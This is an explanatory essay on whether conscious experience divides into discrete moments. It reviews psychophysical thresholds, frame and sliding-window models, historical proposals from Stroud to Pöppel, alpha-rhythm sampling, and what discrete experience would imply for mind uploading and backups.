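# Does conscious experience come in discrete moments, and would that matter for copying or transferring a mind?

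## What would it mean for experience to have a temporal grain?

The temporal grain of conscious experience is the smallest unit of time, if there is one, into which experience divides. Waking experience seems continuous, as when we watch a cloud drift, and some psychologists and philosophers think it is. Others argue that it comes in short separate units that only seem continuous, each lasting a tenth of a second on some estimates and nearly half a second on others. The dispute is still open. *Conscious active inference II*, a 2025 paper that ties consciousness to quantum events inside neurons, treats discrete moments as an established finding. White (2018) reviewed about seventy years of proposals in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?* and concluded that nobody had refuted the idea but that the evidence for it was poor.

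The question also matters for the speculative technology of backing up a mind or moving one from a brain into a computer. People who hope to do this want to know whether the move must interrupt the person's experience. If experience comes in discrete moments, perhaps a transfer could take place between two of them without interrupting it.

A simple experiment shows why the question is hard to settle. In *A Simulated Visual Field Defect Impairs Temporal Processing* (Khodami and Battaglini, 2025), 25 people watched a small striped patch flash twice in the same place on a screen, for 10 milliseconds (ms) each time. The gap between the flashes ranged from 10 to 80 ms, and after each trial the participants said whether they had seen one flash or two. They reported two flashes 12.8% of the time with a 10 ms gap, 63% at 40 ms and 89% at 80 ms. They reported two flashes half the time at a gap of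 about 35 ms.

So at the shortest gaps, two flashes appeared on the screen and people usually experienced one. This could happen even if experience were perfectly continuous, because the early stages of the visual system go on responding for a while after a light goes out. If the response to the first flash hasn't died away when the second arrives, the later stages receive a single long signal. The result therefore doesn't show that experience has a smallest unit of about 35 ms, within which two flashes count as one. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) grant this point in *Time Slices*, even though they believe that perception is discrete.

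The same experiment gives another reason for doubt. Khodami and Battaglini darkened the right half of the screen with a semi-transparent overlay, and the halfway point for flashes on that side rose to about 52 ms. If the threshold were the length of a moment, moments on the right would have lasted about 50% longer than moments on the left. The simpler explanation is that a degraded signal is harder to separate in time.

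### Four lengths that all get called "a moment"

The question "how long is a moment of experience?" can refer to any of four lengths, and researchers have often measured one and drawn conclusions about another.

The flash experiment measured temporal resolution, the shortest interval at which a person can tell two events apart or say which came first. According to Herzog and colleagues, that interval is only 1 to 3 ms for two clicks, about 10 ms for two taps on the skin, about 25 ms for two flashes, and 20 to 50 ms for judging the order of two events correctly.

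An integration window, or binding window, is the time within which the brain combines separate signals into one percept, meaning what a person consciously perceives, as opposed to the stimulus or the brain's unconscious processing of it. These windows are longer, and they vary a good deal with the task. Peter White, who wrote the 2018 review, gave examples in a 2022 letter to the science review *Inference*. If the letters of a word appear at different times, readers still see the word so long as all the letters arrive within about 80 ms. If the dots that make up a letter are split between two displays, people can identify the letter at better than chance even when the displays are 500 ms apart. *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted* (Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog, 2024) describes integration across as much as 450 ms with moving lines.

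The rate at which the percept updates is the one that matters most for temporal grain. If experience doesn't move in steps, this rate doesn't exist. Among those who think experience does move in steps, estimates differ about fivefold. Rufin VanRullen, a neuroscientist who has done much of the modern work on perceptual rhythms, argued in Inference (2022) for about ten updates a second, against a proposal from Herzog's group that implies about two. He illustrates the difference with a film running at 24 images a second. At two updates a second, each step of the viewer's experience would have to take in twelve images and two or three syllables of dialogue.

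The longest of the four is the experienced present, which philosophers usually call the specious present. It is the short stretch of time whose contents seem to be present together, such as the notes of a short musical phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) reports a suggestion that the brain processes behind experienced change and succession last from about 300 ms to 3 seconds or more. An experienced present of that length might be seamless, or it might have a much finer grain, with many shorter moments bound together, as *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) proposes.

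The update rate of experience can't be worked out from its temporal resolution, because a slow percept can contain fine detail about time. Herzog and colleagues compare it with a digital watch. A quartz crystal vibrates many thousands of times a second and a circuit counts the vibrations, but the display changes only once a minute, so nobody could infer the counter's speed from the display. In their two-stage model, fast unconscious processing produces conscious percepts only now and then, and each percept comes with its timing already worked out, as a kind of label such as "this flash lasted 50 ms". White makes the same point about labels by comparing time with space. The percept of a 30 cm line is not itself 30 cm long, so the percept of a 50 ms flash need not last 50 ms.

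In *A guideline for linking brain wave findings*, Menétrey, Vogelsang and Herzog make it a rule to distinguish what a person experiences about time, such as whether two flashes seemed simultaneous, from the timing of the experience itself. For example, people with schizophrenia need a longer delay than others before they notice that two stimuli were out of step. The researchers attribute this to weaker detection of asynchrony and do not think the patients experience longer moments. The distinction is hard to maintain because almost every experiment asks people what they saw and when, and so collects evidence about what they experienced rather than when the experience occurred.

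### Frames, global and local

The usual word for a proposed unit of experience is "frame", borrowed from film, and White found that most of the researchers who use it say little about what it means. By the most common definition, everything inside a frame seems to happen at once, and a person notices that two events happened at different times only if they fall into different frames. In vision, hearing and touch, people can notice a difference in time between events less than 6 ms apart, so by this definition no frame could last longer than that. But the theorists who proposed frames mostly thought they lasted ten or twenty times as long.

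White therefore recommends a definition based on updating. A frame is a unit of experience that begins as a whole, stays unchanged while it lasts, and is then replaced by the next. Its contents can include information about time. An unchanging frame might hold the information that one click came 5 ms before another, just as a still photo-finish print shows who crossed the line first. But the definition requires all the contents of a frame to change together. If colour and sound update at different instants, each when its own processing finishes, there are no frames in this sense.

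Frames of experience could be global or local. Global frames would each take in everything a person perceives, one frame at a time. White names the psychologist Ernst Pöppel as the clearest defender of this view and notes that hardly anyone else holds it. Most proposals concern local frames, which belong to one sense or one process, such as visual attention. Suppose, to use an example of White's, that vision ran in frames of 100 ms and hearing in frames of 70 ms. Even if the two started together, their boundaries would line up only once every 700 ms. Each sense would be discrete, but at most instants no boundary would run through the whole of a person's experience.

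Frames also don't have to come at regular intervals. Some theorists tie them to brain rhythms, particularly the alpha rhythm, which is electrical activity at about 8 to 13 cycles a second that is strongest at the back of the head. But Herzog and colleagues think a percept appears whenever unconscious processing has settled on an interpretation, and the time this takes varies.

A sliding window is an integration window that moves forward continuously. Like a series of frames, it pools signals over time, but it doesn't divide them into separate units. For example, a weather station can publish a rainfall total for each calendar week, or it can publish, every day, the total for the last seven days. Both figures combine seven days of rain, but only the weekly totals divide the year into weeks. If perception works like the running total, each percept depends on the last 100 ms or so of input,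 but there is no instant when one unit stops and another begins.

With a sliding window and steady conditions, whether a person fuses two events should depend on the interval between them. With frames, it should also depend on when the events occur relative to the frame boundaries. If frames last 100 ms, for example, a boundary will separate two events 30 ms apart about 30% of the time. VanRullen and Christof Koch made this dependence on timing the mark of discrete perception in a 2003 paper, which is why so much later work has looked for an internal rhythm whose timing predicts what people see.

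### Discrete experience without gaps

Discrete experience could take two forms. In one, gaps without experience separate the moments. In the other, each percept lasts until the next replaces it, so there is no instant without experience. The watch display is discrete in the second way, since it changes in steps but is never blank.

Both kinds of view have defenders. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*, a 2011 paper built around a computational model of the mind called LIDA, describes conscious episodes separated by short periods with no conscious content. *The Neurobiological Basis of the Conundrum of Self-continuity*, from 2022, likewise describes a chain of moments that appear and vanish with gaps in between. Menétrey and colleagues define discrete perception as not being conscious at every moment, so gaps are part of their definition. Herzog, a co-author of that paper, had left the matter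 open in *Time Slices* (2016), where a percept may either persist until the next one or appear briefly and leave nothing behind it. *Time Slices* adds that experiments cannot distinguish these two possibilities because they can measure only the features that people report.

That seems right, and it is a serious limit. A person can't report a gap in experience during the gap, and what they perceive afterwards may carry no trace of it.

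The word "gappy" can also cause confusion, because philosophers use it for something other than a pause in time. In *Consciousness & Continuity*, Lee calls an experience gappy if its character changes abruptly, like seeing a patch that is red on the left and green on the right, and smooth if it changes gradually, like hearing a pitch slide upward. Lee argues that a discrete experience need not be gappy in this sense, though many people assume it must be. The whole numbers are discrete, since no whole number lies between 4 and 5, but someone counting 1, 2, 3, 4 skips nothing. A rising pitch could likewise pass through a finite series of neighbouring steps without missing any, and be as smooth as an experience can be. So someone who notices no abrupt changes on introspection has learned little about whether experience is discrete.

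### Where the idea came from

The oldest version of this idea is Buddhist. Herzog and colleagues trace it to the Abhidharma school in the third century BC, which held that perception is a series of separate moments of consciousness. The doctrine of momentariness continued to develop for centuries. *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* cites Alexander von Rospatt's history of it, which runs to the early Yogācāra school in the fourth century AD.

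In European science, the idea is usually credited to the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer, who in the 1860s used "moment" for the border between past and future. His original presentation is lost and later writers are unsure what was in it, though some credit him with a basic unit of experienced time lasting about 55 ms. In 1932, Brecher found that two touches, or two lights, had to be about that far apart in time for people to notice that they were not simultaneous, and for a while 55 ms seemed to be a constant of the mind. Later studies found thresholds ranging from a couple of milliseconds to more than a hundred.

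The idea of an experienced present has a separate history. E. R. Clay introduced the phrase "specious present" in 1882, observing that all the notes in a bar of a song seem to the listener to belong to the present, as do all the positions of a meteor crossing the sky. William James made the idea famous in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) and, according to White, suggested a length of some 5 or 6 seconds. James called this stretch the unit of our perception of time, but described its contents as constantly changing, with events entering at one end as they fade out at the other. He wrote that consciousness as a whole is "nothing jointed, it flows", and the image of a stream of consciousness comes from the same book. In modern terms, his view is much closer to a sliding window than to a series of discrete frames.

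The idea that perception comes in frames, like a film, took shape in the 1940s. In 1944 Heinz Ansbacher reported that an arc on a spinning wheel looks shorter than it is, and that the effect grows as the wheel turns faster. Ansbacher could explain the measurements by assuming that vision takes about twelve samples a second, or one every 80 ms. Most later studies found less shrinkage, and White thinks some low-level visual mechanism probably accounts for it. A few years later John Stroud proposed the "psychological moment", which lasts about 100 ms but can range from 50 ms or less up to 200 ms. On Stroud's account, the brain sums its input within each moment, losing all information about order, and people infer motion from the differences between one moment and the next. Menétrey and colleagues connect the popularity of this idea in the 1950s to the arrival of digital computers, which also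 work at a fixed rate.

Stroud's moment had some apparently independent support. Albert Michotte had shown people one object sliding up to another, which then moved off. If the second object left within about 56 ms of contact, the collision seemed to have launched it. With delays between that and 140 ms, the second object seemed to stick briefly before moving, and beyond 140 ms the impression of launching almost never occurred. In 1964 Tim Shallice worked out that moments of about 100 ms would produce this pattern, if the sticking occurred when contact filled a whole moment. White objects that if everything within a moment seems simultaneous, as Stroud said, then a moment has no felt duration, and an object can't seem to stick for the length of one.

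Alfred Kristofferson proposed in 1967 that an inner clock ticks about every 50 ms and governs when attention can switch. By 1984, in a change typical of the field, Kristofferson was proposing several clocks, with ticks 12 to 200 ms apart depending on the conditions.

### Moving a mind between two moments

Nobody can yet transfer a human mind, and the proposals for doing so are mostly thought experiments. *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* (Wiley, 2019) describes the two most discussed. In scan-and-copy, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices, image every slice, work out the wiring from the images, rebuild the brain as a simulation or a physical device, and start it up. The brain's activity stops completely for a time, then begins again in a new place and in new matter. In gradual replacement, microscopic artificial devices take over from the neurons one at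 a time while the brain keeps working, so its activity never stops as a whole. Wiley considers gradual replacement essentially impossible with any technology now in prospect.

Many people would accept gradual replacement but refuse scan-and-copy because they think only gradual replacement lets the person survive. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two do not really differ in this respect. Copying can also be nondestructive, so that the original person lives on, perhaps awake throughout. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, disputes the common view that the stream of experience must then stay with the original.

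A backup is a copy kept in reserve. Ideally it would be a state snapshot, a record taken at one instant of everything about the brain that its later behaviour depends on. Someone could use the snapshot to start a working copy if the original died. The backup interval is the time between one snapshot and the next.

If experience comes in discrete frames, a transfer might make no difference from the inside. The brain would be stopped at the end of one frame and the copy would begin with the frame that would have come next, so no frame would be lost or cut in half. This requires a boundary shared by frames across the brain, and if frames are local, there may be no such boundary, or only an occasional one. The result also depends on whether experience is like beads or a staircase. If it is like beads, blank intervals already separate experiences, so a transfer gap (the time between the last experience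 in the brain and the first in the copy) adds nothing new if it is no longer than those intervals. If it is like a staircase, each percept lasts until the next replaces it, so a transfer that leaves any time without experience introduces a pause where there was none.

The same idea also raises a worry. Suppose that percepts change ten times a second, and that a person makes a backup at midnight and dies at noon. The copy lacks the last 432,000 percepts. Even with a backup every second, it could lack as many as ten. If a stream of experience survives only when each moment leads directly to the next, any backup interval longer than the grain would seem to break it. Wiley reports that some people who think survival requires an unbroken stream believe that restarting the same activity after a break produces a new person with the old one's memories. Even a backup at every percept might not be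 enough, because the processing beneath experience changes far faster than the percept does, and at any instant the brain is already partway through constructing the next one.

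## Do the limits on telling two events apart reveal frames?

The oldest way to look for a smallest unit of experience is to bring two events closer together in time until people no longer notice that there were two. If experience comes in frames, and everything inside a frame seems to happen at once, the length of a frame should determine the shortest interval people can notice. That interval should also be about the same for any pair of events, at least within one sense.

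### How close two events can come

In the 19th century, the physiologist Sigmund Exner found that he could hear two clicks as separate when they were only about 2 ms apart, but two sparks side by side in the centre of the visual field stopped looking successive once the interval fell below 44 ms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Temporal Consciousness*, Pockett repeated the work in 2003 with flashes and clicks lasting 1 ms each. People began to see two flashes at 45 to 50 ms, close to Exner's figure. They could tell a double click from a single one at 2 ms, but heard two distinct sounds only at 10 to 20 ms.

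Most later work uses one of two tasks. In a simultaneity task, people say whether two events coincided, and the threshold is the interval at which they answer "together" half the time. *Event timing in human vision* reports thresholds of 2 to 3 ms for clicks in different ears, 20 to 30 ms for touches, 50 to 60 ms for lights, and more than 100 ms for a flash paired with a beep. In an order task, people say which event came first. Guessers are right half the time, so the usual threshold is the interval at which people are right 75% of the time. For sounds, it is around 20 ms for trained listeners and up to 60 ms for untrained ones. Herzog and colleagues report that people can order events in two different senses about as finely as events in one. That fits poorly with the simultaneity threshold of more than 100 ms for a flash and a beep.

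The time people need to put two events in order also depends on the task. White cites a 2006 study in which Fink and colleagues found that people needed 31 ms for two tones of different pitch, 58 ms for clicks in different ears, 47 ms for identical flashes in different places, and 107 ms for flashes of different colours in the same place. The figure for tones may be low because of a shortcut described in *Short-term cognitive fatigue effect on auditory temporal order judgments*. A low tone followed closely by a high one differs in overall pitch from the reverse pair, so listeners can learn to name the pattern without hearing which tone came first.

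Another measure is the flicker fusion threshold, the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady. Haarlem, O’Connell and colleagues (2024), in *The speed of sight*, measured it in 88 people aged 18 to 35, who looked down a black tube at a small lamp. Each person turned a dial to find roughly where the flicker vanished, then judged 50 flashing lights at rates around that point, in random order. The threshold was the highest rate at which the person still saw flicker 80% of the time. It averaged about 50 flashes a second and ranged from 34 to 61 across individuals. Among the 49 people who did the test three times, about 80% of the variation in results came from stable differences between people.

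These rates are hard to reconcile with long frames. If all the flashes inside a 100 ms frame seemed simultaneous, a light flashing 30 times a second should look steady, because each frame would contain three flashes. But everyone in the study had a flicker threshold above 30 flashes a second, as measured by the random-order test.

People hear the smallest time differences they can detect as a sound's location, not as a gap between two sounds. In *Web-based psychoacoustics*, 200 listeners heard pairs of low tones that reached one ear slightly before the other. The leading ear switched between the first tone and the second, and listeners said whether the sound had jumped from left to right or from right to left. They answered correctly 75% of the time when the difference between the ears was about 28 microseconds (millionths of a second). According to White, people start to hear two successive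 sounds only when the difference reaches about 5 milliseconds.

In vision, two lights that come on one after the other in neighbouring places can look like a single moving light. Herzog and colleagues report that people can see this apparent motion when the lights come on only 3 ms apart. In both hearing and vision, the brain registers a tiny interval and the person perceives a place or a movement. The smallest interval that affects what people perceive therefore can't be the length of a frame, or hearing would need some 36,000 frames a second.

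### The case for a common unit

John Stroud based his psychological moment of about 100 ms on studies of brightness matching, reaction times, the faintest audible sounds, and how short bursts of noise interfere with speech, as well as on pairs of events. The most striking evidence came from Georg von Békésy, who reported in 1936 that the threshold for hearing very low tones changes in steps as their frequency changes. Stroud could calculate where the steps should fall by assuming that hearing adds up its input over 106 ms. White considers the steps evidence of doubtful validity.

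Tim Shallice's argument from Albert Michotte's collisions has a weak point. Shallice supposed that the brain detects a change by comparing one moment with the next, so the impression of launching disappears once contact extends over two or more moments. On this model, an impression of sticking requires contact that fills one whole moment. But Michotte's viewers reported sticking from about 56 ms, which is too short to fill a moment of 100 ms. So the model works only if moments vary in length, which Stroud did allow. White adds that later experimenters, using other displays, found impressions of launching at much longer delays than Michotte did.

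Some researchers still defend moments of this length. *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions* proposes that vision works in moments of 100 to 150 ms and registers a moving object only at the last position it reached in each. This would explain why a moving object seems to be ahead of a flash that appeared level with it. On average, the flash comes halfway through a moment, so the object is seen at the position it reaches half a moment later. The model fits several illusions with one adjustable parameter, which counts in its favour, though each illusion also has rival explanations.

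Ernst Pöppel argued for a shorter unit, of about 30 ms. On this view a stimulus sets off an oscillation in the brain, and events within one cycle seem simultaneous. Part of his evidence was that order thresholds are similar for sight, hearing and touch, which *Resting-state fMRI functional connectivity of the left temporal parietal junction* also takes as a sign of one central mechanism. He also pointed out that when people choose between two responses, their reaction times bunch at intervals of about 30 ms, as do the delays before their eyes start to follow a moving target. In 1987 Madler and Pöppel found that the brain's electrical response to clicks had a 25 ms rhythm, and that this rhythm disappeared when patients were under general anaesthesia. *The Neurobiological Basis of the Conundrum of Self-continuity* adds that people seem to search a memorised list at 30 to 40 ms an item.

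The main support for this case is that these different measurements agree. Hoerl (2026), in *Time Perception*, describes the modern version, a "functional moment" of about 30 to 60 ms, and accepts that such agreement is some evidence for a common mechanism.

White went back to the original studies and found much less agreement. Hirsh and Sherrick, whose 1961 experiments are the main source for the similarity between the senses, reported an order threshold of 20 ms. Performance improved steadily as the interval grew, so a stricter criterion of 90% correct would have given 40 ms, and the results don't favour 30 ms. The reaction-time peaks may be due to chance. In 1974 Vroon sorted 1,200 random values from a bell curve into 30 ms bins and got strong peaks near 45 and 90 ms, although the data contained no rhythm. Pöppel and Logothetis's study of eye movements had only 462 data points. Other researchers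 have found rhythms in reaction times with periods of about 10, 15, 25, 40 and 65 ms. Pockett and colleagues found that the rhythm that disappears under anaesthesia had a period of 50 to 100 ms. Its disappearance is still the most interesting of these findings, because it concerns the difference between being conscious and unconscious, but it doesn't show how long a moment lasts.

### What frames would do to people's answers

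Thresholds alone can't show whether experience comes in frames, because a sliding window would also fuse events that are close enough together. But the two theories differ in how people's answers should change as the interval between events grows.

Suppose that all frames last D milliseconds and follow one another without a break, and that two events, s milliseconds apart, arrive at random with respect to them. The first event is equally likely to land anywhere in its frame. The second lands in the same frame only if at least s milliseconds of that frame remain, which means the first must have landed somewhere in the first D − s milliseconds. So, for intervals shorter than a frame:

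probability that the two events share a frame = 1 − s/D

With frames of 100 ms, two events 40 ms apart share a frame 60% of the time, so people should call them simultaneous on 60% of trials. This proportion falls in a straight line as the gap widens, reaching zero at 100 ms. A noiseless sliding window of 100 ms would give a sharp step instead, always combining events 40 ms apart and never combining events 110 ms apart.

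The same reasoning applies to order judgements. If people get the order right whenever a frame boundary falls between the events and guess otherwise, they are right 75% of the time when the interval is half a frame. White considers 140 ms frames and events 10 ms apart. The events would share a frame 93% of the time, so people would be right on about 53% of trials, barely better than chance. Even with 40 ms frames, viewers judging apparent motion from a 3 ms difference would be right only about 54% of the time.

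If experience came in frames, Hirsh and Sherrick's 20 ms threshold would imply that each frame lasts 40 ms, so nobody should mistake the order of two events 40 ms apart. By White's reading of their results, people were still wrong about 10% of the time at that interval. Random error with a bell-shaped spread, set to give the same 20 ms threshold, produces 9% mistakes at 40 ms without any frames.

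Random error also makes the ramp and the step hard to tell apart. Kelber and Ulrich (2026), in *Evidence against independence of peripheral latencies and central threshold in temporal-order perception*, distinguish two kinds of limit on judging order. One is a constant error, as when Wilhelm Wundt concluded in the 19th century that a light must come about an eighth of a second before a sound for the two to reach consciousness together. The other is inconsistency from one trial to the next. A constant error moves the step to a different interval, while inconsistency turns it into a slope. In the worst case, the slope is identical to the ramp. If the length of a sliding window varied evenly between 0 and D from trial to trial, the chance that it could hold two events s apart would be exactly 1 − s/D.

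In Khodami and Battaglini's two-flash experiment, the halfway point was about 35 ms. Fixed frames of 70 ms would produce that result, but so would a sliding window whose length averaged 35 ms with a standard deviation of 25 ms.

| Gap between flashes | Observed "two flashes" | Frames of 70 ms | Noisy sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 13% | 14% | 16% |
| 40 ms | 63% | 57% | 58% |
| 80 ms | 89% | 100% | 96% |

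Neither fits clearly better. Averaging over 25 people makes the comparison harder, because a group of perfectly consistent observers with different thresholds would also produce a slope.

### Allport's moving lines

In 1968 the psychologist Alan Allport found a way round this with a display in which fixed frames and a sliding window should lead people to different settings. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* describes the experiment in detail. Twelve people, tested one at a time, watched a single horizontal line on an oscilloscope. The line stepped rapidly upward through 12 positions, the screen went blank for as long as the sweep had taken, and the line started again from the bottom. Participants controlled the speed. At slow speeds they saw one line jumping from place to place. As they increased the speed, they saw several lines moving together, until the movement stopped and they saw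 a stationary, flickering block of 12 lines. They had to find that point twice, once by speeding up from a slow start and once by slowing down from a fast one.

If moments last 100 ms and have fixed boundaries, movement could stop at two speeds. When the whole cycle takes 100 ms, every moment contains one complete sweep wherever it begins, so all 12 lines are present in each moment and nothing moves. When the cycle takes 200 ms, the sweep and the blank each last 100 ms. If the moments line up with them, one moment holds all 12 lines and the next holds none, so the block flickers without moving. A person who starts slow reaches the 200 ms cycle first and should stop there, while a person who starts fast should stop at 100 ms. The theory of fixed frames therefore predicts that one setting will be twice the other. A sliding window has no boundaries for the sweep to line up with, so movement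 stops at only one speed.

When people started from a slow cycle, they settled on an average of 95.5 ms. When they started from a fast one, they settled on 81.4 ms, whereas fixed frames would predict about 48 ms. The standard deviations were about 15 ms, so it is unlikely that a few people stopped at double the usual setting.

A second version of the experiment makes it unlikely that the remaining 14 ms difference is a sign of frames. The 12 positions filled the whole screen and the line restarted without a blank interval, so full and empty moments could not alternate. The settings still differed by about 15 ms (86.2 and 70.7 ms). People probably stop turning the control a little early in either direction.

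This is good evidence against Stroud's version, in which moments have a fixed length and follow one another regardless of what is happening. It is weaker evidence against discrete experience in general. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* reports a simulation of Allport's experiment in LIDA, a model in which conscious episodes are discrete but depend on what unconscious processing has gathered. The simulated observer stopped at 96 ms in both directions in the first version and 84 ms in the second. Its timing had been adjusted to fit data on human perception, so its agreement with Allport's result shows only that one kind of discrete model is compatible with that result. The sliding-window account is also disputed. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019) argue in *Building perception block by block* that simple sliding windows cannot explain apparent motion.

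Robert Efron tested another prediction of fixed frames, that the durations people perceive should be whole multiples of the frame length. He asked people to compare the durations of successive lights and sounds. Those shorter than about 120 to 130 ms all seemed to last equally long, and above that, perceived duration increased smoothly. So there may be a shortest perceived duration, but longer ones don't seem to be multiples of it.

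### No single length fits

White's main objection is that no proposed frame length fits more than a selected part of the evidence. Proposals run from under 5 ms to about 200 ms, and White thinks their supporters have mostly cited the findings that agree with their own figure and given little attention to the rest.

The shortest proposed unit is a "time quantum" of 4.57 ms. Geissler and colleagues suggested that the brain's activity is organised in multiples of it. White tested this against a wider range of data, using 81 average thresholds from a survey of published studies. Fifteen of them (18.5%) fell within a tenth of a quantum of a whole multiple, slightly fewer than the 20% expected by chance. Many studies have also found that people can detect a gap of only about 2 ms in a sound, less than half the supposed quantum.

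Integration windows vary as much as thresholds do. A flash looks brighter the longer it lasts, up to about 150 ms, but for dim lights the summing can continue for about 300 ms. Loudness builds up over about 200 ms. Motion perception usually draws on 80 to 130 ms of input, but under some conditions people can combine information about motion over as much as 3 seconds. In the Inference letter, White argues that each process integrates for as long as its task requires and then delivers its result, so results enter conscious perception piecemeal.

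Even a single window can change length with the stimulus. In 1978 Di Lollo and Wilson showed people 24 dots on a five-by-five grid and asked which position was empty. The dots came in three groups, A, B and C. Group A always ended 10 ms before C appeared, and B always ended 20 ms before, but the experimenters varied how early A came on. If frames were fixed, this should make no difference, because the gaps to be bridged stayed the same. But the longer A had been on, the more often people picked one of its positions as the empty one. This happened because a brief flash stays visible for a while after it ends, and a flash that has already lasted 100 ms or so does not. White treats this as evidence against frames. It is evidence against frames of fixed length, but it is equally strong evidence against a sliding window of fixed length, since A ended just as recently in every condition.

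White also thinks local processes can explain effects that look like frames. In the 1940s Kenneth Craik noticed that people following a moving target with a pointer corrected their aim about twice a second, as though they acted in steps. With practice the corrections became more continuous, so the steps probably belonged to an early stage of learning the skill. Fink and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the different order thresholds they found. Different groups of cells respond to changing pitch and to motion, and each group has its own limits.

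### Frames that are local or variable

The best reply is that Stroud and Pöppel were right that perception is discrete but wrong that its moments have one fixed length. VanRullen and Koch allowed for this in 2003, when they described perception as constant "within a snapshot of variable duration". In a 2016 review, VanRullen suggested that several rhythms may coexist even within vision, with the alpha rhythm sampling visual input and a slower one governing attention. Herzog and colleagues do without a regular rhythm. Percepts in their two-stage model can carry fine detail about time, so neither a 3 ms nor a 107 ms threshold is evidence against it.

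This reply accounts for most of the evidence above, but it removes the test, because the probability 1 − s/D depends on a fixed D. If perception spent half its time in 50 ms frames and half in 150 ms frames, two events 40 ms apart would share a frame 47% of the time, and about 10% of pairs 120 ms apart would still seem simultaneous. With more frame lengths, the straight ramp becomes a curve much like that of a noisy sliding window. Efron and David Lee met the same difficulty in *The Visual Persistence of a Moving Stroboscopically Illuminated Object* (1971), a study of a spinning line lit by a flashing lamp. They reported that their results were formally consistent with either frames or persisting images, but frames could explain them only if frame length varied with the brightness and wavelength of the light and with how far the eye had adapted to it.

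Frames that vary in this way explain little unless something independent of the thresholds fixes their length. Otherwise, a researcher can assign a 31 ms frame to tones and a 107 ms frame to colours, and no result could prove this wrong. In *What Happens in a Moment*, Elliott and Giersch (2016) work with a moment of 50 to 60 ms, but their own experiments suggest that the brain processes some events within it one after another. If that can happen within a frame, failing to notice that two events were separate no longer shows that they shared one.

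If frames are local, the brain also has to match what we see with what we hear, although their frame boundaries rarely coincide, and it has to store results that are ready before the next frame opens. White asks why a result would be unconscious while it is stored and conscious once it is in the frame, if its content is the same. The threshold data also provide no frame length that someone could use to time stopping a brain between two frames.

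White suggests an experiment that would not depend on people's ability to tell two events apart. Researchers could cut a stream of sights or sounds into short pieces and scramble the order within stretches of 30 ms, then 50 ms, and so on up to 200 ms. If perception collects its input in frames, people should cope fairly well until the scrambled stretches become longer than a frame, and then their difficulty should rise sharply. In 2018, White found no study that had tried this at the scale of milliseconds.

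## Do brain rhythms divide perception into samples?

If frames vary in length, a theory of them needs something other than thresholds to determine how long each one lasts. The usual candidate is the alpha rhythm, whose cycle of about 100 ms is close to Stroud's psychological moment and to many integration windows. Researchers can record it through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) without asking people what they saw.

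The German psychiatrist Hans Berger discovered the alpha rhythm in 1924. For decades researchers took it as the sign of an idling brain, and only in the 2000s did they come to think that it inhibits regions a task doesn't need (Jensen and Bonnefond, 2026, *The alpha rhythm*). It is strong in people at rest and usually weakens when they look attentively at something, which counts a little against the idea that it cuts vision into frames.

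### From a rhythm to a frame

The hypothesis starts from excitability, the readiness of neurons to respond to a signal. The excitability of large numbers of visual neurons rises and falls with each cycle of the alpha rhythm, so a faint flash is more likely to be seen at some points in the cycle than at others. According to the hypothesis, signals that arrive within one cycle merge into one percept, while signals in different cycles stay separate. The integration window is therefore one cycle long, and people with faster rhythms should have finer temporal resolution.

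Suppose the cycles work like frames laid end to end. If someone's rhythm runs at 8 hertz (Hz, or cycles a second), each cycle lasts 125 ms, so two flashes 40 ms apart will fall in the same cycle 68% of the time. At 13 Hz, each cycle lasts 77 ms, and the flashes will share a cycle 48% of the time. What a person sees on a given trial should also depend on the rhythm's phase, the point it has reached in its cycle when the flashes arrive.

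The argument is weakest where it moves from rhythmic changes in excitability to the merging of events into a single moment. A radio whose volume rises and falls ten times a second makes some words easier to catch than others, but it doesn't chop the broadcast into pieces. So the evidence has to support three separate claims: that people's sensitivity varies in time with the rhythm, that people with faster rhythms have finer temporal resolution, and that experience itself comes in frames. Each of the first two could be true without the next.

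Francisco Varela and colleagues tested the merging step directly in 1981. They showed people two lights in quick succession, at an interval where they only sometimes looked simultaneous, and timed the lights to the phase of each person's alpha rhythm. Whether people saw the lights as simultaneous depended on the phase. If that result had held up, it would be the best evidence for alpha frames, because the interval between the lights stayed the same and only their position in the cycle changed. A follow-up in 1988 found a smaller effect, and later attempts to replicate it reportedly failed.

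Milton and Pleydell-Pearce returned to the question in 2016, in *The phase of pre-stimulus alpha oscillations influences the visual perception of stimulus timing*. Using electrodes where the strength of alpha changed with attention, they compared its phase between trials where people judged the lights simultaneous and trials where they didn't. The phase differed during the last 52 ms before the lights came on, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.042).

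### Wheels that turn backwards

In films, the wheels of a moving wagon often seem to turn backwards because the camera records only a series of still images. In 1996 Dale Purves and colleagues reported that people sometimes see the same effect in continuous light. We would expect this if vision takes samples.

Suppose ten spokes pass a given point every second and vision takes 13 samples a second. Between samples, the wheel advances by 10/13, or 77%, of the distance between spokes. Because the spokes all look alike, the result looks the same as a 23% move backwards, and people tend to see the shorter move. The backward impression should be strongest when the wheel seems to slip back by a quarter of the distance between spokes, which happens when spokes pass at three quarters of the sampling rate.

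VanRullen, Leila Reddy and Christof Koch found in 2005 that the illusion was most common when the pattern repeated about ten times a second, which implies a sampling rate of about 13 a second. The illusion also depended on attention, so they proposed that attention takes the samples. A year later they reported that when the illusion set in, the EEG changed at around 13 Hz, the upper edge of the alpha band.

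Keith Kline, Alex Holcombe and David Eagleman had already offered another explanation in 2004. They showed people two identical moving patterns side by side. Usually only one pattern reversed at a time, whereas both should have reversed together if vision took snapshots of the whole scene. The periods of forward and backward motion also varied in length, the way periods of seeing each picture do when the two eyes view different pictures and perception alternates between them. On their account, a moving pattern weakly excites some of the neurons that detect motion in the opposite direction. After long viewing tires the neurons for the true direction, those for the opposite direction occasionally respond more strongly, and the pattern appears to reverse.

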